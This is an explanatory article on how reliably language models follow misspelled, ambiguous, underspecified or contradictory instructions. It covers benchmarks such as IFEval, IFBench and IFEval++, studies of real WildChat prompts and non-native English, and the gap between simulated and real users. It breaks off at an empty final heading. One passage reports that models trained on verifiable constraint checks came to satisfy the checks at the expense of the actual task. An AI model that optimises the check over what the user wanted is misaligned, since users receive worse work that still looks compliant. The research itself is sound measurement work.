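# How reliably language models follow ambiguous, inconsistent and imperfectly worded instructions

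## What following an instruction means, and how a prompt can be imperfect

A large language model is a computer program that takes a text, called the prompt, and produces another text in reply. Most users give it instructions, such as to translate a letter, explain an error message or summarise a report in at most 200 words. Instruction following means producing an output that meets the requirements stated in the prompt. Each requirement that can be checked, such as the 200-word limit, is a constraint. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) defines instruction following as satisfying the constraints while also doing the task. Under this definition, a 150-word text on an unrelated subject would fail because it does not summarise the report, even though it keeps to the limit.

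When people write prompts, they often misspell words, forget to say what they want, write ambiguous sentences, make conflicting demands, or change their minds halfway through. Researchers have removed these faults from the prompts in most tests of instruction following, so a model that scores well may still handle ordinary prompts badly.

### How models learn to follow instructions

A model that has only learned to predict the next word of ordinary text tends to continue a prompt rather than carry it out. After "Summarise this report", it might produce three more items for a to-do list. Developers change this with further training. In supervised fine-tuning on instructions, or instruction tuning, they train the model on many instructions paired with good responses, which makes similar responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or rank the model's own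 responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred.

Goldstein and colleagues describe these as the early methods. More recently, developers have added reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a short program checks each response and the result serves as the reward. This works well for a word limit, because a program can count words easily and unambiguously, but it doesn't work well for a funny tone.

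### IFEval and its successors

The same kind of program can grade a finished model. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) applied that idea in IFEval, which became the standard test. Each of its 541 prompts has one or more constraints from a list of 25 types. Some specify how many words, bullet points or paragraphs to write. Others require or forbid certain keywords, require lower case throughout, ban commas or fix the closing phrase.

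IFEval has a strict mode, which checks the response as it stands, and a loose mode, which also accepts a response that passes once the program has stripped out asterisks or an opening line such as "Sure, here it is:". Developers can count single constraints or whole prompts. In the strict count of whole prompts, a response passes only if it meets every constraint. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, write this rule as a product. For a prompt *x* with *k* constraints and a response *r*,

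pass(*x*, *r*) = *v*₁(*x*, *r*) × *v*₂(*x*, *r*) × … × *v*ₖ(*x*, *r*),

where each *v* is 1 if the response meets that constraint and 0 if it does not. One zero makes the whole product zero. The choice of count matters: in November 2023 GPT-4 met 83.6% of IFEval's single constraints but passed only 76.9% of its prompts.

Models have since come close to a perfect score. In November 2026, LLM Reference's *IFEval* page, which collects published scores, listed 96.5% for Sarvam-105B on the strict count of whole prompts, and 92.4% for LG's much larger K-EXAONE 2.0. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, was near the top at 96.7%. When such a small model scores that well, the test no longer separates strong models from weak ones.

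Part of the reason is that developers train models on the same kinds of constraint that IFEval tests. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a 300-prompt test made by adding constraints of 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, to real user requests. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it, though it has the same format as IFEval. The models had learned to follow IFEval's constraints better than constraints in general.

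IFBench scores have since risen, but unevenly. In late 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Grok 4.3 first on its *IFBench Benchmark* page, with 83.3%. Among recent open-weight models, *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports 73.7% for its own model, 73.6% for DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash and 59.9% for GLM-5.3 Flash. A model's general ability does not reliably predict its ranking. Ai2 (2026), the institute that created IFBench, reported in May that Claude Opus 4.7 and two smaller Claude models scored between 54% and 59%, although Opus 4.7 was near the top of Artificial Analysis' overall index. In the same report, Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis suggested that this is because laboratories focus on coding and tool use, which rarely improves precise instruction following.

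Harder tests combine more constraints. Xu and colleagues spread up to three over a conversation and require the last response to meet them all. The best of their 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so on 48.4% of the tasks that a program could check, and the average was 25.1%. For most models, the pass rate with three constraints was only about a third of the rate with one. Goldstein and colleagues found that scores also depend on how much of a document each constraint covers. When each constraint applied to one section, Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.88 out of 1 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.94. When every constraint applied to the whole document, the two fell to 0.65 and 0.66, while the open-weight Kimi K3 held up better at 0.84.

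IFEval and IFBench measure only whether a response meets the constraints, not how well it does the task, so the poem about ducks would pass. Training on such checks can lower the general quality of responses. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained a version of the 8-billion-parameter model Tülu 3 this way, its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general response quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Their trained models tended to prioritize the constraint over the task. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice, such a model would tend to avoid repetition even if that made the recipe worse.

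The alternative is to use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output, but judges make errors of their own. Xu and colleagues found that replacing one judge with another changed a model's score by 5 to 9 points, though it barely affected the ranking of models.

Researchers often prepare prompts in ways that remove much of what makes real ones difficult. Zhou and colleagues filtered out illogical combinations of constraints, had a model rephrase the rest and then edited them by hand. Pyatkin and colleagues kept a list of constraints that conflict with each other and never combined them. Xu and colleagues discarded any task that a strong model could not solve in eight attempts. These steps are sensible because a program cannot grade a prompt that has no right answer. Some faults still remain. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language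 Models in Instruction-Following*, ran an automatic checker over the original IFEval prompts, and many of those it flagged were indeed flawed or ambiguous.

### One request, altered in six ways

The request "Summarise this report in at most 200 words" is about as free of flaws as a prompt can be. Its passing set, the set of all outputs that satisfy it, contains every summary of the report of 200 words or fewer. Each alteration below affects that set differently.

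| Alteration | What the user writes |
|---|---|
| Reworded | "Give me a summary of this report, no longer than 200 words." |
| Misspelled | "Sumarise this reprot in at most 200 wrods." |
| Underspecified | "Summarise this report." |
| Ambiguous | "Summarise this report's findings on men and women over 60 in at most 200 words." |
| Contradictory | "Summarise this report in at most 200 words and quote its conclusion in full." (The conclusion has 300 words.) |
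| Revised later | "Summarise this report in at most 200 words." Then, after the reply: "Make it 100." |

A rewording does not change which responses pass, so it should not change the quality of the response. The response itself may differ, since two different summaries of 180 words both pass. "No longer than 200 words" is a rewording of the original, but "under 200 words" is not, because it rules out a summary of exactly 200 words. Prompts that share an intent but differ in such details are called cousin prompts, and a dependable model should follow each one as written.

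A reader can tell what text was intended in a misspelled prompt, so the ideal response is the one the corrected prompt would get, with no remark about the spelling. But if the user types "20" for "200", the prompt is a correctly spelled request for something else, and a reader can't detect the error from the wording. Small errors in markup can also cause large problems. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an unclosed code block, after which a model may treat the remaining instructions as code.

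An underspecified prompt leaves out a requirement the user has. For example, a user who writes "Summarise this report" may need 200 words for a newsletter. A good 600-word summary would follow the prompt perfectly but be of no use, because the prompt allows outputs the user would not accept. Every prompt leaves countless things unsaid, so an omission makes a prompt underspecified only if the user would reject an output because of it.

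Whether the model should fill the gap or ask depends on how serious a wrong guess would be. A summary is quick to redo, so the model can usually choose a reasonable length and briefly state its assumption. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives a more serious example, in which a user asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all the files. For such cases, the *Model Spec* recommends working out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and asking clarifying questions as appropriate.

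An ambiguous prompt has two or more readings that call for different outputs. In the table, "over 60" may describe only the women or both groups, and a summary that covers men of all ages is wrong on one reading and right on the other. The model can ask which reading is meant, or it can choose the more likely one and tell the user that it has done so. It needs to do neither when a single output satisfies every reading. For example, "Summarise the report and its appendix in at most 200 words" could set a limit for each text or for both together, but two summaries of 100 words satisfy both readings.

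No response can satisfy a contradictory prompt, so its passing set is empty and the product in the formula above is always zero. A good model can still disclose the problem by telling the user that the demands conflict. OpenAI's 2025 document recommends being explicit about an instruction that cannot be met and then attempting the rest, or declining if there is no way to proceed. In the table's example, the conflict is apparent only after reading the report's conclusion, so a model has to compare the prompt with the report before it can disclose anything.

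Many conflicts are milder than that. Tian and colleagues classify a request for a code summary "with extensive detail" as conflicting instructions, and Zhou and colleagues give five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words as an example of constraints that clash. Five paragraphs of three words each would satisfy both of Zhou's constraints, though the result would be silly. Under the strict definition, such prompts are hard or ill-advised but not contradictory.

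An instruction that comes after another can revise it rather than contradict it. If a user asks for a summary of a report in "at most 200 words" and then says "make it 100", the ideal response is a summary of the same report in about 100 words, with everything the user did not mention left unchanged. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same authority. Developers who build applications on a model outrank the users of those applications, so a user's later request for 500 words would not lift a 200-word limit set by the developer. When it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the assistant should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant. OpenAI has since revised the rules, and it published a reorganised version in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026),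 this version has an updated chain of command for resolving conflicts and a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Responding well to a faulty prompt requires a model to understand what the user intended, and OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, argues that models must go beyond interpreting the specific instructions they receive and understand human intentions.

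The categories overlap, because a missing detail can make a prompt ambiguous. If a user attaches two reports and writes "Summarise this report in at most 200 words", the prompt does not specify which report, so "this report" has two readings. *Specifications* (2024), a paper on engineering with language models, discusses a prompt that mentions Venice without making clear whether the user means the one in Italy or the one near Los Angeles. It treats the prompt as ambiguous and recommends adding the missing information. The rules of *Mis-prompt* (2025), a benchmark of faulty prompts, allow a detail to be removed only if its absence makes the question ambiguous.

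One workable way to tell ambiguity from underspecification is to check whether particular words in the prompt have competing readings. "This report" and "Venice" do, so those prompts are ambiguous. Another example from *Specifications* is a request to match a word, which is underspecified because it doesn't mention capital letters. When a prompt is ambiguous, the model can list the readings and let the user pick ("the March report or the June one?"), but it can't list everything a prompt leaves out.

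### Accuracy, consistency and reliability

Suppose researchers write each of ten requests in five ways without changing its requirements, which makes 50 prompts. Accuracy is the share of the 50 prompts for which the output passes. Consistency is the share of the ten requests for which all five versions pass or all five fail. Reliability is the share of the ten requests for which all five versions pass.

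| Model | Results | Accuracy | Consistency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passes all five versions of eight requests, fails all five of the other two | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| B | Passes four of the five versions of every request | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| C | Writes 250 words whenever the limit is 200, and fails every version of every request | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Model C is consistently wrong, which shows that consistency alone doesn't make a model good. A developer who trained only for consistency could end up with a model like it. Models A and B have the same accuracy, and an ordinary benchmark with one version of each request might well give them similar scores. But their users would have very different experiences, because people can learn which requests never work with model A, while any request to model B may fail because of how someone happened to phrase it.

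Real models fall between A and B. Dong and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 95.9% on IFEval's original prompts, but it passed an original and all nine of its cousin prompts in only 78.4% of cases.

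## How real users write, and what spelling, grammar and fluency change

The companies that run chatbots keep most conversations private, so much of what researchers know about ordinary prompts comes from one public collection. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a website that gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their conversations published. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the site gathered just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. English accounted for 53% of the turns, Chinese 13% and Russian 12%. In a sample of the English conversations, 62% opened with a request for writing help and only 7% with a request about code.

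Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin*, created a second source, ShareLM, by combining WildChat with several other public datasets. They also added a browser plugin through which people can donate their own chats. ShareLM held 2.3 million conversations with more than 40 models. Because it includes WildChat, a study that uses both does not have two independent samples.

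### What people type

Most prompts are short. *PromptPrint* (2026) took 20 prompts from each of 1,034 WildChat users and found a median length of 98 characters, or about a line and a half of print. The average for WildChat as a whole is much higher, at 296 tokens (the word fragments that models process), probably because some users paste in long documents. People still write little in longer conversations. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 real dialogues in which someone worked on a single task over several turns. The average user sent seven messages totaling 150 words.

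Typing errors are common even among people who write prompts for a living. *PromptSet* (2024) ran a spelling checker over programmers' prompts and, after removing likely names and code terms, was left with almost 17,000 flagged words. Only 33% to 40% of a hand-checked sample were real mistakes, but that still means about one prompt in eight contains a typo. The researchers also found typos in their own prompts.

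Coding agents are models that use tools to change software over many steps. *RealSWE* (2026) analysed 718 opening requests to these agents and found that most were casual, confident commands. It started from 5,851 recorded sessions but discarded many, partly because the text logged as the user's turn did not always come from the user.

Faults in the content of users' requests are also common. In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 label 1,000 English WildChat dialogues and found such faults in 22.6% of them. Users most often left out something the model needed, followed by giving too much information and then giving made-up details. The labels did not cover spelling or grammar, so the share of conversations with some imperfection is presumably higher.

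All these figures describe users of WildChat and similar services, who are not typical. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a later, larger version of WildChat with 2024 conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. At the start of the study period, simple factual questions made up 62% of Copilot tasks but only 32% of WildChat's. WildChat users resembled Copilot's most active users, probably because the site was on Hugging Face, a platform popular with AI developers. Many of the later conversations came from programs sending thousands of prompts built from the same template.

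Hicke and Tomlinson also followed about 12,000 Copilot users for up to six months and found that their habits barely changed. The complexity of a person's messages rose by 6% to 10%. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as these changes. If people rarely learn to write better prompts through practice, models will have to handle the prompts people already write.

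### FABLE and the cost of imperfect English

Many of those prompts come from people whose first language is not English. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (September 2026) introduced FABLE, a dataset for finding which features of non-native English lead to worse answers. They began with 173,726 opening prompts in English and Chinese from WildChat and ShareLM, all for writing tasks such as composing an email, editing a text or inventing a story. They then had the model Qwen3-32B translate Chinese prompts from this pool into English several times each, with deliberately varied fluency.

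The variation followed a rubric that teachers use to grade learners' essays. It has five dimensions, each with levels from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent):

- Content: how relevant and well developed the ideas are.
- Organisation: whether the ideas come in a logical order.
- Vocabulary: range and choice of words.
- Language use: grammar and sentence construction.
- Mechanics: spelling, punctuation, capital letters and formatting.

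The levels varied separately, so one translation could combine rich vocabulary with terrible spelling. This produced 190,911 English variants. In one example, the lowest-level version begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate", and the highest-level version begins "Your foreign friend is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates". Both continue with a request for a reply of about 120 words that introduces the food and recommends a dish.

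Zhou, Lin and Jurgens gave the same 5,000 variants to 34 open-weight models with between under 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. A judge model, Qwen3.8-27B, graded each answer from 1 to 5. The judge was given a clean translation of the request instead of the flawed one, so it could not lower a grade just because the prompt was badly written.

The models did not copy surface errors, and answers to prompts full of misspellings had about as few mistakes as other answers. But prompts with weaker content, organisation or vocabulary got answers that were weaker in the same ways. This second result comes from only three models, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, none of which was among the 34.

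To measure the effect on quality, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens fitted a linear regression to the answers of all 34 models:

quality = *a* + *b*₁ × content + *b*₂ × vocabulary + *b*₃ × language use + *b*₄ × mechanics + controls

The regression controlled for model size, model family, prompt length and answer length. Each *b* is the change in quality, on the five-point scale, associated with one extra point on that dimension of the prompt. The four values ranged from 0.04 to 0.14, and those for content and mechanics were larger. Organisation is missing because its scores correlated too closely with the others for the regression to separate its effect.

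Under the regression, a prompt that is one point better on all four dimensions would gain at least 0.26, while a tenfold increase in model size went with a gain of only 0.21. A fluent writer using a small model could therefore get answers about as good as a less fluent writer gets from a model ten times the size.

The effect varied by task. Grammar and mechanics mattered relatively little in translation requests, and content and vocabulary mattered less in editing and personal writing than in other tasks. For fiction, prompts with richer vocabulary tended to get slightly worse answers.

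These differences may not all be effects of language. The content score measures how fully a prompt develops its ideas, so it partly reflects how much the user has told the model. "Write a poem for my sister" is fluent, but a prompt that also describes the sister gives the model more to work with. To reduce this problem, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens compared pairs of prompts with similar meanings. Content, vocabulary and mechanics still had positive effects, organisation had almost none, and better grammar was associated with slightly worse answers. The grammar result may be an artefact of including all five overlapping scores in the same regression. The comparison also used only the same three models as before.

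Another weakness of FABLE is that a model generated its poor English. Human raters gave 100 of the variants an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning, but no one has shown that the errors match those of real learners. Chinese was also the only source language, and speakers of Spanish or Arabic make different mistakes.

The scoring is also noisy. On 100 answers, the judge's grades correlated at 0.55 with the average of two human graders, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking. The model that scored the fluency of the prompts did slightly worse, correlating at 0.47 with the official proficiency levels of 656 learner texts. This noise is unlikely to have created the overall pattern, which appears across many models and tasks, but it makes the ranking of the individual dimensions uncertain. FABLE also leaves out proprietary models and everything after the first answer,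 so it does not show whether users can make up the difference with a follow-up message.

### Spelling errors in translation prompts

In an earlier study, *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) found that spelling had the largest effect. They added errors to the instructions in four translation prompts, leaving the language names and the source text intact. They tested six models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters) on Czech to Ukrainian, German to English and English to Chinese.

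For each type of error, they calculated the correlation between translation quality and how similar the altered prompt was to the original. A high correlation means that quality fell steadily as the errors got worse.

| Type of error | Example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | "Reaajaky fgo trormm" | 0.77 |
| Spelling by sound | "Tranzlate thees from" | 0.75 |
| Casual phrasing plus misspellings | | 0.65 |
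| Typical misspellings and typos | "Tranzlate dhiss from" | 0.49 |
| Learner's phrasing plus misspellings | | 0.44 |
| Casual phrasing | "change lang" | 0.44 |
| Learner's phrasing | "Make this text in" | 0.18 |

Simplified phrasing did little harm, and it helped with one of the four prompts. The choice of prompt mattered more than most realistic errors, so a good prompt with a few mistakes could beat a mediocre one with none. The correlations measure how regularly quality fell, not how much, so a type of error with a high correlation could still have a modest effect.

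Schmidtová and colleagues read the worst outputs and found that the translations themselves had often changed very little, but the models had added other text. They repeated the source sentence, wrote "here is your translation" or explained their choice of words, although the prompts stated or implied that they should output only the translation. Sometimes they answered in the wrong language. The errors in the prompts had mainly made the models worse at following instructions. A person could usually find the translation in such an output, but a program that accepts only the translation would fail. GPT-4o-mini was an exception, since its lower scores more often reflected worse translations.

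Even when the instruction contained so many random characters that no person could read it, the models often produced a valid translation, presumably because the two language names and a sentence in one of those languages were enough to suggest the task.

### Why the two studies disagree about spelling

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens conclude that surface mistakes matter less than higher-level qualities of a prompt, whereas Schmidtová and colleagues found that spelling errors did the most harm. Distinguishing between copying an error and being affected by it resolves part of the conflict. The models in FABLE did not copy misspellings, but mechanics, which includes spelling, was one of the two dimensions that best predicted the quality of their answers. This finding fits the translation results better than the conclusion of *Lost in Translation* suggests. The two studies also roughly agree that clumsy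 grammar and phrasing do less damage.

The remaining differences probably come from how the studies were set up. Schmidtová and colleagues never varied the content of a request, which was FABLE's other strong predictor, so content could not explain any of the variation in their results. They also misspelt requests much more heavily. Their program altered characters with a probability of up to 0.4, while FABLE's published example of the lowest level has one misspelt word, "intoduction".

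The difference in scoring also matters. The translation study compared each output with a reference translation, so an unwanted opening line lowered the score even if the translation was perfect. FABLE's judge gave an email or a story a general grade, which the same line would barely lower. Typos are therefore less of a concern for a user who wants help with a letter than for a developer whose software has to read the output. The models differ too. Those in the translation study date from 2024 or early 2025, while FABLE includes several from 2026.

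### Why simulated users mislead

Both studies look at a single answer. To test a whole conversation, researchers need someone to reply to the model. People are slow and expensive, so researchers often have another language model play the user, but these simulated users do not write like the people in the chat logs.

The most direct evidence comes from τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with 451 people and kept the 165 tasks and the agent, GPT-5.2, the same. Each person read a description of a customer's problem and played that customer. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 different models as the customer. GPT-4o shows the typical differences:

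| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have at most three words | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite word such as "please" or "sorry" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| change approach, as in "let's try my email instead" | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, simulating the same customer, gave these details in full sentences, said it did not remember the order number and finished in three turns. When the agent made mistakes, people tended to be blunt ("Wrong reservation"), while the simulators politely suggested something else.

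This made the agent's job easier. It succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers, and its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people. The rate was lower with four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models playing the customer badly. One of the four sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

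Simulated users are also unreliable when they grade the conversation afterwards. GPT-5.1 rated the agent considerably more human-like than people did, and gave much higher ratings for willingness to use it again. The benchmark's automatic check, which compares the final state of the database with the expected one, did not match people's opinions either. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures.

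The human side of the comparison is also limited, because the participants lived in the United States, 89% of them had English as their main language, and they were acting out someone else's problem. Agents might have even more trouble serving customers whose flights have really been cancelled, or who write the kind of English that FABLE imitates.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, found a similar gap outside customer service. They took 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, extracted the user's goal from each and gave it to 24 simulators to pursue. A model then described how each user behaved, for example how they made requests and how they reacted to answers, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into 500 groups. If *P* is the distribution of real users over those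 groups, *Q* that of simulated users and *M* the average of the two, the gap is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

Here KL(*P* ‖ *M*) is the sum of *P* × log(*P*/*M*) over all groups. The result is zero if real and simulated users fall into each group at the same rate, and it grows when a simulator omits common behaviour or produces behaviour that is rare among real users.

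Two sets of real users with similar goals differed by only 0.028 in coding and 0.020 in writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest simulator in coding, differed from real users by 0.246 in coding and 0.466 in writing. UserLM-8b came closer in writing, at 0.411, but its training data included WildChat, so it may have seen some of the test conversations. Larger models were not reliably better. In coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected solutions and asked for alternatives the way people do, but it didn't imitate their terse, businesslike commands, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm.

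Some of this gap may come from the assistants, since the real users were talking to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and the simulated ones to a newer Qwen model. People may well write differently to a better assistant. But that would not easily explain the excess pleasantries, which also appeared in τ-bench, where everyone had the same assistant.

Adding a few mistakes to a simulator's messages does not make it realistic. Liu and colleagues ran a grammar checker on simulated conversations and found that GPT-5.2, told only to act as a human user, had an error rate of 9.9, close to real users' 9.2. But it wrote 659 words per conversation, more than four times as many as real users. More detailed instructions can also make a simulator less realistic. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and get frustrated after errors. Its share of polite messages fell from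 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks, but its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%. Its overall similarity to people, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Mixing simulators has worked somewhat better. When Mehri and colleagues chose at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each coding conversation, the gap shrank from 0.246 to 0.226. That is still about eight times the difference between two groups of real users.

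## The same request in different words: measuring reliability

Two people who want the same thing rarely type the same words, and a test with one prompt per request cannot show whether a model copes with that. To measure it, Dong and colleagues built IFEval++, which adds nine cousin prompts to each of IFEval's 541 prompts, and a stricter score called reliable@k. For a group of *k* prompts, with one response *r* to each prompt *x*,

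reliable@*k* = pass(*x*₁, *r*₁) × pass(*x*₂, *r*₂) × … × pass(*x*ₖ, *r*ₖ).

A group scores 1 if all *k* responses pass and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average over all 541 groups. When *k* is 1, the group contains only the original prompt, so reliable@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Dong and colleagues credit Cao and colleagues (2024) with measuring how models perform on the worst of several equivalent wordings, and Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) with calling for tests that use several prompts per task.

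### Repeating a prompt is a different test

Models usually choose each next token partly at random, so a model can pass a prompt on one run and fail it on the next. An older score, pass^k, measures this instability by running one prompt *k* times and counting it as passed only if every response passes. For IFEval++, Dong and colleagues by default had the models always choose the most likely token. This removes the randomness, so when a model passes one cousin prompt and fails another, the difference between the prompts caused the change.

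They also ran IFEval's original prompts ten times each with the randomness on, using four open-weight models:

| Model | One response | Same prompt, ten times | Ten cousin prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |

Every model's score fell more with cousin prompts than with repetition. Llama-3.3-70B's score fell 21.1 points with cousin prompts and 6.5 points with repetition. A developer who runs a prompt ten times before releasing an application therefore learns rather little about how it will handle users' own phrasing.

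### Do failures cluster?

GPT-5 had an accuracy of 95.9% on the original prompts. If it failed each prompt independently with a probability of 4.1%, it would pass all ten prompts in about 66% of the groups (0.959¹⁰). If it always passed or failed a whole group together, its reliable@10 would equal its accuracy, 95.9%. Its actual reliable@10 was 78.4%, which suggests that its failures cluster on certain requests.

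This calculation assumes that all ten prompts are equally hard. The cousin prompts are unlikely to be easier than the originals, because six of the nine in each group add a constraint or change a detail, and models generally did worse on those. If the cousins were easier, so that GPT-5 passed 97.6% of all the prompts, independent failures alone would produce a score of 78.4%.

The results for single types of constraint don't depend on this assumption, because they cover all ten versions of each request. GPT-5 wrote entirely in capital letters for 80.4% of the prompts that required it. If its failures were independent, it would have succeeded on all ten versions of about 11% of these requests, but it did so for 44%. It met the word limit in 96% of prompts that had one, and in all ten versions of 88% of those requests, compared with the 66% expected if failures were independent.

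Clustering is even more obvious in weak models. Qwen3-0.6B has an accuracy of 58.0%. If its results on different prompts were independent, it would pass all ten prompts in only 0.4% of groups, but it did so in 22.2%.

### How Dong and colleagues built IFEval++

They began with a pilot experiment on word limits. They used GPT-5-mini to turn 48 IFEval prompts that specify a length into templates, in which a program could change the number and choose between "at least", "at most" and "around". Combining these three phrasings with 76 lengths from 50 to 800 words gave 3 × 76 × 48 = 10,944 prompts.

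Qwen3-8B's success varied sharply with the number requested. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many responses fail, even though any response that meets the first limit also meets the second. Of the three wordings, "around" was the hardest. The larger Qwen3-32B was also unstable.

The full benchmark varies prompts in three ways, and each original gets three cousins of each kind. One original asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep. Its cousins include:

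- **Rewording:** a request for "a blog-style article" on the same subject, again at least 400 words long. The grading does not change.
- **Distractor:** the original prompt plus a harmless constraint, in this case to write plain text with one blank line between paragraphs. The program checks only the original constraint, so a response that ignores the new one can still pass.
- **Changed detail:** a request for around 450 words, with the grading adjusted to match. Some constraints have no detail to adjust, such as a demand for JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. For these, the task changes and the constraint stays.

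Only rewording leaves the request the same, because a distractor gives the model something extra to do and a changed detail calls for a different output.

A language model wrote the cousin prompts, so some could have been impossible or mismatched with the grading. Dong and colleagues therefore had GPT-5-mini check every prompt, with the source code of the grading functions in its instructions. They tested this checker by planting errors in prompts. It caught 898 of 900 errors while they were still refining its instructions, and 2,997 of a further 3,000.

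They also fixed errors in IFEval. One prompt required the model to repeat a request containing commas word for word, but also to use no commas. Another required the letter "o" at least six times, but the checking program accepted only responses with fewer than six.

Planted errors may be easier to spot than accidental ones, so some faulty prompts could remain in the benchmark. GPT-5 passed every prompt in 78.4% of the groups, so those prompts can at least be satisfied, but some of its failures in the other groups may be due to faulty prompts.

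### Results for 46 models

Dong and colleagues tested 20 proprietary and 26 open-weight models, the newest from September 2025. All of them scored much lower on reliable@10 than on accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy | Reliable@10 | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84.3% | 61.6% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | 61.6% | 27.9% | 54.7% |
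| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 61.8% |

The last column gives the loss as a share of the model's accuracy, so GPT-5's 18.3% is a loss of 17.5 percentage points. GPT-5 had the smallest relative drop of all the models and Qwen3-0.6B the largest.

Accuracy predicts reliability only roughly. Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th among the open-weight models on accuracy but 7th on reliable@10. Larger models were usually more reliable, though Qwen3-14B beat Qwen3-32B. Training matters as well as size. Llama-3.3-70B scored 71.0%, while its predecessor Llama-3.1-70B, which has the same number of parameters, scored 57.1%.

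The drops in the table combine all three kinds of cousin prompt. Scores for the original plus three cousins of a single kind separate them:

| Model | Accuracy | Reliable@4, rewording | Reliable@4, distractors | Reliable@4, changed details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% |

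Three rewordings lowered GPT-5's score by 5.5 points and Llama-3.3-70B's by only 3.2. When prompts were only reworded, Llama was almost as reliable as GPT-5. It fell clearly behind only when the prompts gained a constraint or changed a detail. Even Qwen3-0.6B lost 29% of its accuracy to three rewordings, less than half of the 61.8% in the headline figure, so that figure should not be quoted as the effect of wording. Scores did keep falling as groups grew to as many as 16 rewordings, and GPT-4.1-mini pulled ahead of Qwen3-8B, which had looked about equally reliable in small groups.

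Reliability also depended on the constraint. When models had to follow all ten versions of a request instead of a single prompt, the average score of six of the stronger models fell by 3.1 points for requests for a title and by 41.0 points for requests to write entirely in capitals. Qwen3-32B wrote in capitals for 69.2% of single prompts, but did so for all ten versions of only 12.0% of requests. Dong and colleagues suspect that models have not learned well which tokens contain lower-case letters. They suggest that models have trouble with word limits for a similar reason, since the number of tokens in a text differs from the number of words.

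Like IFEval, IFEval++ is in English and grades only whether responses meet constraints. Researchers dispute how much apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring, but scoring is unlikely to explain the failures on IFEval++, because a program can count words however a response is phrased.

### When rewording breaks the format

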